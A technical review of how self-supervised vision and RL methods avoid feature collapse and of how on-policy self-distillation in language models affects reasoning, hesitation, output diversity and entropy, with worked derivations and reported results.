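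Chen and He offer a different account, in which SimSiam alternates between fitting the network to a stored target for each image and resetting each target to the network's latest output. Ideally, each target would be an average over many crops, and they suspect that the predictor makes up for using only one. To test this, they removed the predictor and used a running average of each image's features as its target. Accuracy reached 55.0%, compared with 0.1% with neither the predictor nor the average. This supports their view of the predictor, but they say it doesn't explain why the network avoids collapse.

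### A version with two numbers

*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) explains why linear networks that predict their own features do not collapse to a constant. Its equations reduce to a case with two trainable numbers.

Let each image be a single number $x$ with mean zero and variance 1. Each crop adds its own random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The student multiplies its input by $w$, the predictor multiplies the result by $p$, and a live teacher multiplies the other crop by $w$. Collapse means $w = 0$. With very small training steps and a predictor that learns $\kappa$ times as fast as the student, the rates of change are

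$$\dot w = p\,w\,\big[1 - (1+\sigma^2)\,p\big], \qquad \dot p = \kappa\, w^2\,\big[1 - (1+\sigma^2)\,p\big]$$

The best value for $p$ is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is below 1 because the noise in one crop gives no information about the other crop. While $p$ is positive and below this value, the predictions are too small on average. Training treats the target as a constant, so raising $w$ reduces the error and the student grows.

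Now multiply the first equation by $2w$ and the second by $2p/\kappa$. The right-hand sides become identical, so the difference between the left-hand sides is zero, and

$$w^2 - \frac{p^2}{\kappa} = c$$

where $c$ keeps its starting value throughout training. If $c$ is positive, $w^2$ can never fall below it, and the student cannot collapse. Take $\kappa = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$, $w^2 = 0.5$ and $p = 0.1$ at the start. Then $c$ is 0.49, $p$ rises to 0.5, and $w^2$ rises to 0.74. A bad start can still end in collapse. With $w^2 = 0.01$ and $p = 1$, the predictions are too large, and $w$ shrinks to zero while $p$ barely moves.

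The same model reproduces the failures of SimSiam. Without the stop-gradient, the student's equation becomes

$$\dot w = -w\,\big[(1-p)^2 + \sigma^2(1+p^2)\big]$$

The bracket is positive whenever there is noise, so $w$ decays to zero from every starting point. Removing the predictor but keeping the stop-gradient fixes $p$ at 1 and gives $\dot w = -\sigma^2 w$, so $w$ still decays to zero.

A faster predictor makes $c$ larger and collapse less likely. But $w^2$ can change only by the change in $p^2$ divided by $\kappa$, so the student hardly learns when the predictor is very fast. Tian and colleagues saw something similar on STL-10, a small image dataset. Accuracy was about 40% when they computed the best linear predictor again for every batch, compared with 74–75% when they trained the predictor by gradient descent.

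Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero, can cause collapse. When it acts on both numbers with strength $\lambda$, $c$ fades away, along with the protection it gave, and collapse becomes a stable resting point. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, every start ends in collapse if $\lambda$ exceeds 1/8. At $\lambda = 0.1$, once $c$ has faded, the predictor goes to zero from any value below about 0.14 and settles at about 0.36 from any value above it. Yet a little weight decay helps in practice. On STL-10, it raised the accuracy of BYOL with a linear predictor from 70.6% to 74.5%, probably because it makes the student's final size depend less on its random starting weights and more on the data.

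An averaged teacher lags behind the student as the student's features grow, so the target starts small and rises gradually. Tian and colleagues call this an automatic curriculum. The lag makes training more stable, but if the average moves too slowly, more features start too weak to avoid collapse.

### How far the linear analysis reaches

Real features have many dimensions. Tian and colleagues show that the predictor tends to align with the correlations among the student's outputs. Once it does, each independent direction follows its own version of the two equations. The proof assumes linear networks, equal variance in every direction, a symmetric predictor matrix, and a teacher whose weights are always proportional to the student's.

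The symmetry assumption matters a great deal. On ImageNet, SimSiam scored 0.1% with a symmetric linear predictor and 68.1% with an unrestricted one. The theory explains the failure, because the symmetric predictor doesn't align in time, but it doesn't cover the unrestricted predictor that works. *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2022) addresses why a trainable linear predictor helps when it could learn to copy its input. It attributes most of the benefit to the predictor matrix's off-diagonal entries, which mix different features.

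Better evidence for the theory comes from DirectPred, a method that Tian and colleagues derived from it. DirectPred sets the linear predictor from the measured correlations instead of training it by gradient descent. In a BYOL run of 300 passes over ImageNet, it reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for the usual two-layer predictor.

What the network learns depends on the distortions. *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision* (2021) proves, for a close relative of DirectPred, that a linear network keeps the features that the distortions leave unchanged and drops the rest. The person who chooses the crops and colour changes therefore decides, without labels, which features the network drops. If two species of bird differ only in colour, heavy colour distortion teaches the network to ignore the difference.

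### A conserved quantity in reinforcement learning

An agent can learn features in much the same way, by predicting the features of its next state from those of its current one. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that this prediction, unlike a value estimate, is not grounded in reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, the features still cannot collapse.

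Let $\Phi$ be a table with one row per state and one column per feature. A matrix $P$ predicts the next state's features. If $x$ and $y$ pick out the rows for the current and next states, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| P^\top \Phi^\top x - \mathrm{sg}\big[\Phi^\top y\big] \big\|^2$$

The product $A = \Phi P$ holds the predictions for all states. Write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $A$. The proof needs three facts:

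- If $P$ is the best possible predictor for the current features, the gradient with respect to $P$ is zero, so $\Phi^\top G = 0$.
- With the stop-gradient, $\Phi$ affects the loss only through $A$, so gradient descent gives $\dot\Phi = -G P^\top$.
- Multiplying by $\Phi^\top$ gives $\Phi^\top \dot\Phi = -(\Phi^\top G)P^\top = 0$.

It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\Phi^\top \Phi\big) = \dot\Phi^\top \Phi + \Phi^\top \dot\Phi = 0$$

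The entries of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ determine the length of each feature column and the angles between columns. Training can rotate the columns but can't shrink them or bring them together, so two features that start out different never become the same.

This agrees with the two-number model. In the limit of infinite $\kappa$, the predictor is always optimal and $w^2$ stays constant. A model with a single feature then can't learn anything, but a model with several can still rotate them toward more useful ones.

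The theorem does not rule out a feature that is constant across states. Such a feature is perfectly predictable and keeps its length. In a two-state example that Tang and colleagues analyse, the constant feature even scores highest on their measure of captured information. An agent with only one feature could therefore produce the same output in every state. If several features start at right angles, at most one of them can become constant.

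Tang and colleagues also report that when moves between states are equally likely in both directions, training never lowers this measure, and the rotation tends to bring the features toward the strongest patterns in how states follow one another. The features may stop at a weaker set of patterns. For less symmetric processes the measure can fall, and in one three-state example training barely changed it.

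The proof assumes that the predictor is always optimal, that training steps are infinitely small, and that each state has its own row in the table. In 100 randomly generated environments with small but finite steps, two features that started perpendicular stayed nearly perpendicular. They moved toward each other when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. Larger steps caused partial collapse even with the stop-gradient in place and no noise added to the predictor.

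### Partial collapse

Partial collapse is easy to miss. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) distinguishes complete collapse, where all features shrink to a single point, from dimensional collapse, where they fill only part of the space. If three images have the features (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), both numbers vary, but the second always equals the first, so it adds no information and the features lie on a line.

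Contrastive methods push different images apart, which prevents complete collapse, but the paper finds dimensional collapse in them too. It attributes this to strong distortions, which can drown out some feature directions, and to gradient descent, which in networks with several layers tends to favour solutions that use few directions.

SimSiam has no term that pushes features apart. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) argues that partial collapse explains why SimSiam's accuracy drops with smaller networks. In partial collapse, every output number can vary widely while duplicating others, so Chen and He's measure of spread would not detect the problem. Detecting it requires a measure of how many independent directions the features use, such as effective rank.

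### Centring and sharpening in DINO

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron et al., 2021) introduces DINO, a method that avoids collapse without a predictor. An averaged teacher and a student each turn image crops into probability distributions over a fixed set of outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learns to match the teacher's distribution. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones.

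This arrangement could collapse in two opposite ways. One output could take all the probability for every image, or every image could get the same uniform distribution. DINO uses a separate adjustment to prevent each.

Centring subtracts a running average from the teacher's raw scores. Suppose the average is (4, 1), and two images score (5, 1) and (3, 1). Before centring, both score highest on the first output. Afterwards their scores are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the second image now scores highest on the second output. Centring stops any one output from dominating, but it encourages uniform distributions.

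Sharpening has the opposite effect. It divides the scores by a small number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. For the scores (1, 0), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the first output's probability from 0.73 to 0.88. DINO's teacher uses temperatures of 0.04 to 0.07, below the student's 0.1, so its targets concentrate more probability on the highest-scoring outputs than the student's predictions do.

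*Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review, explains how to tell the two kinds of collapse apart. The training loss is the sum of the teacher's entropy, which measures how evenly the teacher spreads its probability across outputs, and the KL divergence between teacher and student. The divergence falls to zero in both kinds of collapse, but the entropy falls to zero if one output gets all the probability and rises to its maximum if the distribution is uniform.

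*The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) trained DINO on a hundred ImageNet classes without centring. The average output vector grew rapidly, and the model collapsed. The features did worse at classification as that average grew.

Caron and colleagues also found that DINO's training failed to converge if they copied the student's weights into the teacher at every step. SimSiam can use the student's current weights on both sides because its predictor makes the sides different, but DINO has no predictor. Copying the weights only once per pass through the data worked surprisingly well. The averaged teacher outperformed the student throughout training, which Caron and colleagues attribute to averaging over many versions of the student.

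### Constraining the features directly

These devices all prevent collapse indirectly, and people have to find the right combination by experiment. *LeJEPA* (2025) replaces them with an explicit constraint. It still predicts one view's features from another's, but drops the separate teacher and the stop-gradient. A second loss term, SIGReg, pushes the features toward an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction.

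SIGReg, the regularisation term in LeJEPA, pushes a network's features towards an isotropic Gaussian, a distribution with equal spread in every direction. This one term penalises both complete collapse, where the output is constant, and dimensional collapse, where the features have no spread in some directions, as when they all lie on a line. LeJEPA proves that an isotropic Gaussian gives the lowest worst-case error on later tasks, and tests the method on more than 60 network designs, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters.

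Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, show that the trained features don't reach an isotropic Gaussian distribution. They say the constraint is too weak in practice and conflicts with the other half of the loss. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is unrelated to its direction, but matching two views ties them together. Their alternative, PolarReg, constrains lengths and directions separately. On ImageNet, it matched LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. So an explicit constraint can prevent collapse even when the features don't reach the target distribution, and the isotropic Gaussian may be stricter than necessary.

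A constraint of this kind also applies only to the overall distribution of the features. An isotropic Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so the features can keep changing during training while their distribution stays the same.

### Features that degrade without collapsing

DINO's successors drifted when developers trained them for much longer. These models divide an image into small patches and compute one vector for each patch and one for the whole image. The whole-image vector is useful for classification, and the patch vectors are useful for tasks such as outlining objects.

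*DINOv3* (2025) reports that during long training, scores on whole-image tests kept rising while scores on patch-level tasks fell. Early on, a patch's features resembled those of the patches that belonged with it. By 600,000 training steps, they also resembled those of many irrelevant patches elsewhere in the image. The model still distinguished images well, so a check for complete collapse would not have detected this problem.

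The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the teacher. Let each row of a matrix $X$ be the feature vector of one patch, scaled to length 1. The Gram matrix $XX^\top$ then contains the similarity between every pair of patches. The extra loss penalises the difference between the student's Gram matrix and the earlier teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \big\| X_{\text{student}} X_{\text{student}}^\top - X_{\text{earlier}} X_{\text{earlier}}^\top \big\|^2$$

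This anchor preserves the relations between features but leaves the features themselves free to rotate, which avoids a weakness of anchors that hold activations to a fixed direction. For example, if two patches have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), a quarter turn changes them to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Their similarity is zero before and after, so the loss doesn't penalize the turn. It does penalize a change that makes the two patches alike.

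According to *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026), Gram anchoring repaired the degraded local features after about a million steps. *HERO* (2026) uses the same method in a model for microscope images of tissue. Its developers froze the teacher from step 200,000, before the patch features had begun to degrade, and used it as the anchor for a further 20,000 steps. Choosing such a checkpoint requires testing the patch features to find when they began to degrade, because the whole-image scores were still improving at that point.

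The repair's effects vary across tasks and models. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes using patch features to recover what a patch looks like from using them to match the same part of an object across views. Anchoring a mid-sized model to a checkpoint from the original DINO greatly improved matching but had mixed effects on appearance recovery. In a larger model, it improved appearance recovery in the deep layers but didn't consistently improve matching. The Gram matrix compares patches within one view, so the extra loss doesn't directly preserve agreement between views.

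### Networks that predict their own activations

In the methods above, the student predicts features computed from a different view or a later state. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, removed that difference. They trained ordinary classifiers to output, along with the class, a prediction $\hat a$ of their own hidden activations $a$ on the same input:

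$$\mathcal{L} = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\,\|\hat a - a\|^2$$

Here $L_c$ is the usual classification loss, $n$ is the number of activations, and the two weights balance the loss terms. The method uses no stop-gradient, so training can improve the prediction or change the activations to make them easier to predict.

A network that predicts its own activations has two trivial solutions. The output layer can copy the activations, since it takes them as input, or the activations can shrink toward a constant that the output layer learns. The labels counteract complete collapse, because a network with constant activations cannot distinguish classes.

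Premakumar and colleagues tested small networks on handwritten digits, a standard image network on photographs of ten kinds of object, and a text network on film reviews. They expected self-prediction to make the networks simpler, and measured complexity by the spread of the weights in the final layer and by the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many effective dimensions a trained network uses. Both were lower with self-prediction on all three tasks. On digits, the threshold generally fell further as $w_s$ rose.

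Accuracy mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, with a small gain on film reviews. On digit classification, the networks with 64 or 128 hidden units stopped learning the main task when $w_s$ was 20 or 50. Premakumar and colleagues think the extra task was too demanding for networks that small. Accuracy would look similar if the activations had shrunk toward a constant.

*Self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a blog post about the work, addresses the suspicion that the network simply copies its activations. If $W$ is the matrix that turns activations into predictions, perfect copying means that $W$ equals the identity matrix $I$. The post reports that $W$ moved toward $I$ but the difference did not shrink to zero, and it attributes the remaining difference to local optima.

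The formula they give for the gradient points to another explanation. Leaving out the offset, the gradient with respect to $W$ is

$$2\,(W - I)\,a a^\top$$

averaged over the inputs. It is zero only if $Wa = a$ for every activation that occurs in training. If training has settled, $W$ can differ from $I$ only in directions that the activations never use, and those differences cost nothing. A lasting gap between $W$ and $I$ is therefore compatible with perfect copying, or with training that stopped early. Copying was harder in the photograph experiment, where part of the target came from before the layer that the output reads.

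A commenter on the post raised the other trivial solution, in which the network always predicts zero and training shrinks the activations to match. The method would then be an indirect penalty on large activations. The researchers agreed that comparing the method directly with such a penalty would be worthwhile. The narrower final-layer weights are slight evidence against this explanation, since a classifier with smaller activations would need larger weights to produce equally confident answers.

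## How does a language model act as its own teacher, and what can it lose?

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher and student differ in their prompts, whereas BYOL creates the difference with crops and a predictor. The teacher's prompt contains extra text, such as a worked solution or an error message, which usually adds information from outside the model. The student will not have this text after training.

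### One token, step by step

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, illustrate the method with a small coding request. The prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that uses `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is that the list should leave out n. One round of training goes like this:

1. The student writes a complete answer from the request alone.
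2. The training program builds a second prompt from the request and the feedback, and appends the student's answer unchanged.
3. The model processes this text in a single pass, which gives the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position. The teacher writes nothing.
4. Gradient descent moves the student's probabilities, computed without the feedback, toward the teacher's.

At most positions the two sets of probabilities nearly agree, so little changes. They differ just after `n`, where the student went on to write `+`. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two tokens are possible there:

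| Next token | Student | Teacher | log(teacher/student) | Gradient on the student's raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.50 | +0.70 |
| `)` | 0.10 | 0.80 | +2.08 | −0.70 |

A step of size 1 lowers the score for `+` by 0.7 and raises the score for `)` by 0.7, which cuts the student's probability of writing `+` from 0.90 to 0.69.

Reinforcement learning gives much less specific feedback. The usual comparison is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and checks each one. In its simplest form, every token in an answer gets the same credit, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, each token in a wrong answer gets −0.25, including the tokens that were fine. If all eight are wrong, every token gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

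### Three versions of the method

Developers already commonly train a student model on its own answers with a separate model as the teacher. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the recent models trained this way. In January 2026, three papers proposed nearly the same way to do this without a separate teacher.

| Method | Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's weights | Training tasks |
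|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | A worked solution from a dataset | Frozen | Mathematics |
| SDPO | An error message, or a correct answer that the student wrote to the same question | Averaged, or mixed with the initial weights | Code, science, tool use |
| SDFT | An expert's demonstration | Averaged | Science, tool use, medicine, new facts |

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. They used it to train three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and tested the models on problems from three mathematics competitions. After 100 steps, average accuracy had risen from 37.1% to 42.5% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 61.2% to 61.4% for the 4-billion one, and from 61.8% to 63.4% for the 8-billion one. The best GRPO checkpoints scored 37.7%, 62.7% and 64.0%, respectively. OPSD's best checkpoints scored higher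 than these at all three sizes, but choosing checkpoints by their test scores inflates both methods' results, so the gain is clear only at the smallest size.

OPSD generated one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. Robert and Qader caution that computation does not fall by the same proportion as generated tokens, because scoring an answer takes extra passes through the model.

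Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), developed by Hübotter and colleagues, uses whatever feedback the task provides. On 131 contest-style programming problems, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. On science and tool-use questions, where the feedback indicated only whether an answer was right or wrong, the teacher received one of the student's correct answers instead. SDPO scored 70.2% overall, and GRPO scored 66.6%.

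In the coding experiments, Hübotter and colleagues also averaged the teacher's token scores into one number per answer, so that credit was as coarse as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helped, as did the token-level detail. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small older model, did worse with SDPO than with GRPO, presumably because a model that uses the feedback in its prompt poorly is a poor teacher.

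In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) compare their version, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce demonstrations token by token. In one experiment, they taught a 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The model got 89% of direct questions fully right after SDFT and 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% and 80%, respectively.

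On a tool-use task, the model chose the right call 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with a demonstration in its prompt, which supports using the prompted model as the teacher. With a 3-billion-parameter model, however, SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

SDFT students sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text", although their prompts contained no source text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly removed the phrase. The phrase was harmless, but it is an example of a general problem in which the student learns to write as if it had information that only the teacher receives.

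### How much does the solution contribute?

Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that, in mathematics, the OPSD student learns what the solution contains. Qwen3 models can answer directly or in a "thinking mode", where they first write a long chain of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues got their best results when the student answered directly and the teacher used thinking mode during training, and the student was then tested in thinking mode. The teacher therefore differed from the student both in seeing the solution and in using thinking mode.

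In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) separated the two by running the same training without any solution. Training this way accounted for much of the improvement in Qwen3-1.7B. They suggest that training improves access to reasoning skills the model already has, since both modes share the same weights. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) takes a similar view, calling such teachers "thinking switches" in its full title.

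In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a larger model's reasoning and found that the student gained about as much whether or not that reasoning ended in the right answer. Correct and incorrect reasoning pushed the student's probabilities in nearly the same direction at most tokens. Their effects differed mainly on the final answer, which makes up little of the loss.

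So a verified solution in the teacher's prompt may correct the student less than it appears to. The finding may not apply to code, where an error message can identify the exact line that failed.

### Why the student stops hesitating

A model writes less and expresses much less doubt when its prompt contains a full solution. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model usually got wrong. It measured doubt by counting occurrences of ten words that often mark uncertainty, such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps".

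| Solution in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers explain only part of the drop, because the rate also falls, from 14 uncertainty words per thousand tokens to fewer than 5.

Kim and colleagues then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers. The copy trained on answers the model wrote without help scored 51% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, close to the original model's 55%. The copy trained on answers the model wrote with the full solution in its prompt scored 20%. These assisted answers were also about a sixth as long, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of being shorter.

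The same thing happened to a lesser degree in on-policy training. SDPO with full solutions cut the model's AIME accuracy by about 40% in relative terms, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Leaving the reasoning out of the solution made the drop smaller but didn't prevent it.

These losses seem to conflict with the results of Hübotter and colleagues, who present shorter answers as a benefit. In one of their chemistry examples, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens with 25 uses of "Wait" and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the tasks are. When the training and test questions are much alike, a model can learn a direct route to the answer and stop checking its work. In competition mathematics, unfamiliar problems keep coming up and the first attempt is often wrong, so the model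 needs to check for mistakes.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the solution is the cause. They trained Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode with several teachers and averaged its accuracy over three competitions, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Teacher | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy |
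|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| The student's initial weights | Yes | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped when it was not given the solution and did harm only when it was, so on-policy distillation is not harmful in itself. The model in the last row scored 6.4 points below the original, a relative drop of 17% and the worst result among the five thinking models. All five lost accuracy, though one lost less than a point.

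To see where the harm might come from, Kaur and colleagues compared the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to each token in the student's answers. In an answer that ended up wrong, the student had written "But wait". The log-ratios of the probability under the teacher, which had the solution, to that under the student were −1.96 and −4.97 for these two tokens, so the teacher's probability for the second was less than a hundredth of the student's. The teacher discouraged reconsideration here, perhaps because text that follows a complete solution rarely contains second thoughts. In principle, a teacher with the right answer could instead encourage reconsideration at exactly the points where the student is going wrong.

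Students trained this way wrote fewer such words. Uses of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 per thousand tokens with the larger teacher and the solution, but only to 3.79 with the same teacher and no solution. Accuracy fell mainly when answers could be long enough for reconsidering to help. The trained models matched or beat the originals with answers limited to 4,000–8,000 tokens, but fell behind at 32,000–38,000. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that the missing words cause the drop in accuracy.

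Much of the conflict with Zhao and colleagues probably comes from whether the student trained with thinking on or off. When Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with thinking on, its score fell from 59.1% to 53.2%, but it stayed at 59.0% with thinking off. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports the same contrast for SDFT, with losses of 8 to 11 points on each of the three competitions when thinking was on.

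Even that pattern has an exception. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B trained in thinking mode rose from 34.0% to 38.1% with training answers of 256 tokens, but fell to 32.7% with training answers of 2,048 tokens. Its test answers became longer in both cases. The benchmarks are small, so some of this difference may be noise, but the amount of text that the teacher scores may also matter.

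These results suggest two partial remedies. One is to give the teacher less information. In Kaur and colleagues' runs, a prompt with only the final answer did less damage than one with a full solution, and they note that Composer 2.5, a coding model from the company Cursor, learned from a teacher with short hints. The other is to limit the effect of the teacher's scores on hesitation words. Zhao and colleagues had already found that stylistic and connecting words produced larger gaps between teacher and student than mathematical tokens did, and capped each token's contribution to the loss. According to Kaur and colleagues, later versions of OPSD leave hesitation words out of the loss.

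### Fewer ways to solve a problem

Average accuracy can rise while a model loses some of the solutions it used to find. Researchers check for this by comparing pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, with pass@16, the share of questions that the model gets right at least once in 16 attempts. Suppose model A answers each of two questions correctly half the time, while model B always gets one right and never the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but model A's pass@16 is almost 100% and model B's is 50%.

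Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) made this comparison on science questions in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. They trained the self-distilled models with the SDPO recipe, giving the teacher one or three of the student's own correct answers as examples.

| Training | Qwen3-8B pass@1 | Qwen3-8B pass@16 | Olmo-3-7B pass@1 | Olmo-3-7B pass@16 |
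|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Self-distillation, one example | 72.7 | 78.7 | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Self-distillation, three examples | 73.4 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 75.3 |

Self-distillation did better than the other kind of training with one attempt and worse with sixteen. The table compares the two kinds of training with each other, so it doesn't show that self-distillation reduced the model's pass@16 from its level before training.

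Nicolicioiu and colleagues offer a theory of why the variety shrinks. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $c$ a correct answer placed in the teacher's prompt. If training minimises the reverse KL to a frozen teacher, plus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving $\pi_0$, the best possible student is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid c)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big]\Big)$$

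Training raises an answer's probability according to how much more likely the examples make it, and correctness matters only in the choice of examples. Suppose two methods both solve a problem, and the model uses method A twice as often as method B. An example of either method multiplies the teacher's odds in favour of that method by four. Since two thirds of the examples use A, the optimal odds of A with $\beta = 0$ are $2 \times 4^{2/3 - 1/3}$, or about 3.2 to 1. If the new student then supplies both the teacher and the examples for a second round, the odds reach 6.5 to 1. A penalty with $\beta = 1$ lowers the first-round odds to 2.5 to 1, which is still above the original 2 to 1. A reward for correctness would raise the probability of both methods by the same factor and leave the odds at 2 to 1, at least at the optimum.

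More varied examples may not solve the problem. In a path-finding task, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained models on graphs where several routes of different lengths led to the target. The self-distilled models relied on the easy routes and failed on test graphs where some routes were blocked. They still failed when the teacher's examples came from other models and covered many routes.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that SDFT raised the share of questions solved at least once by about the same amount for every number of attempts up to 128. This looks like the opposite result, but they compared SDFT with the original model and supervised fine-tuning, not with reinforcement learning. A method can improve on the starting model at every number of attempts and still gain less from extra attempts than GRPO does. The two also differ in the direction of the KL divergence, which affects how much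 variety remains.

### What forward and reverse KL do to entropy

The entropy of a student $p$, the same measure of spread as in DINO, is $H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that training with the forward KL leaves the student with more entropy than the teacher, and they give the exact difference.

The proof is short. At a minimum of the loss, multiplying the student's output weights by a number slightly above 1 must leave the loss unchanged to first order. That multiplication scales every raw score $z(v)$, and the gradient on each score is $p(v) - q(v)$, so averaged over contexts

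$$\mathbb{E}\sum_v \big(p(v) - q(v)\big)\,z(v) = 0$$

Each score equals $\log p(v)$ plus a constant that is the same for every token. The constant cancels because both distributions sum to 1, which leaves $\mathbb{E}\sum_v p(v)\log p(v) = \mathbb{E}\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$. The left side is minus the student's entropy. The right side is minus the teacher's entropy, minus the forward KL. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,H(p) = \mathbb{E}\,H(q) + \mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

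In self-distillation the last term is rarely zero, because the teacher's input contains information that the student's doesn't. Suppose adding the solution to the teacher's input raises its probability of "yes" to 0.9 in half of the cases and leaves it at 0.5 in the rest, and the student's input doesn't distinguish these cases. Minimizing the forward KL then gives the student a probability of 0.7, the average of the two. Its entropy is 0.61, which is the sum of the teacher's average entropy (0.51) and the remaining KL (0.10), as the identity requires. Minimizing the reverse KL instead gives a probability of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.56.

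An average of many teachers, each with its own solution, can be useless for a particular problem. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhu and colleagues in which the student learned such an average and lacked the information it needed at test time.

No such identity holds for the reverse KL. In Zucchet and Linderman's simulations, it usually pushed the student's entropy below the teacher's, unless the student was too limited to imitate the teacher well. In self-distillation this loss can compound, since a student with less entropy becomes a teacher with less entropy. When they trained Olmo 3 7B on chemistry questions with SDPO, entropy collapsed under the reverse KL but remained stable under SDPO's default, which mixes the forward and reverse KL and uses a slowly averaged teacher. They ran each setting only once.

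This agrees with what developers found by trial. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with each direction of the KL divergence and tested it on the 2025 AIME. With the forward KL, its score rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps, then fell to 41.1% after 100. With the reverse KL, it scored 37.5% after 50 steps and 35.0% after 100. Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT from the reverse KL but report that the forward KL worked best, and Zucchet and Linderman note that the published SDFT code uses the forward KL.

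The identity is only a limited safeguard. It compares the student with the teacher, and a solution in the prompt can lower the teacher's entropy so much that the student ends up with lower entropy than it started with. The identity also describes the end of training on a fixed set of contexts, but self-distillation runs are often short, and the contexts change with the student's answers. Entropy per token is also a poor measure of how varied the solutions are. On the science questions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues' self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16.

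### Does self-distillation reduce forgetting?

Fine-tuning on a new task often damages older abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that self-distillation largely avoids this because the student trains on its own answers and the demonstration changes the teacher's predictions only moderately. On the tool-use task, the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning. When they trained one model on three skills in turn, it kept each skill while learning the next with self-distillation, but lost each one as soon as training on the next began with supervised fine-tuning. They acknowledge that self-distillation still causes some loss of earlier abilities.

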